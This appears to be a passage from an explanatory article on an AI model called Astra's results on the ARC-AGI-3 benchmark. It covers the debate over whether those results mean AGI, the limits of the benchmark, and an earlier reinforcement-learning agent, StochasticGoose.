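OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but declined to call the model AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The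 real world is less predictable, and people often have to decide which problem is worth solving. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation for its next benchmarks.

The foundation has always described its benchmarks as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, with new versions as the gap changes, so this reply is not a change of standard, though it may look like one. The harder problem for its position is that if each test is replaced once models pass it, it is hard to say what evidence would be enough to show AGI. The foundation defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and Astra has met that standard for one kind of skill.

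The rise in scores also doesn't show that open-ended play produced the ability. Astra is a language model with extensive human knowledge, and its shorthand resembles the algebra and computer code in ordinary training data. As with SIMA 2, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without games and compare them on the private set to separate the effect of play from that of pretraining.

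An agent that learned only from games would be an even more direct test. The closest example in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025. It used reinforcement learning and a small image-processing network to predict which moves would change the screen, and concentrated its search on those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games by trying as many promising moves as it could until some completed a level.
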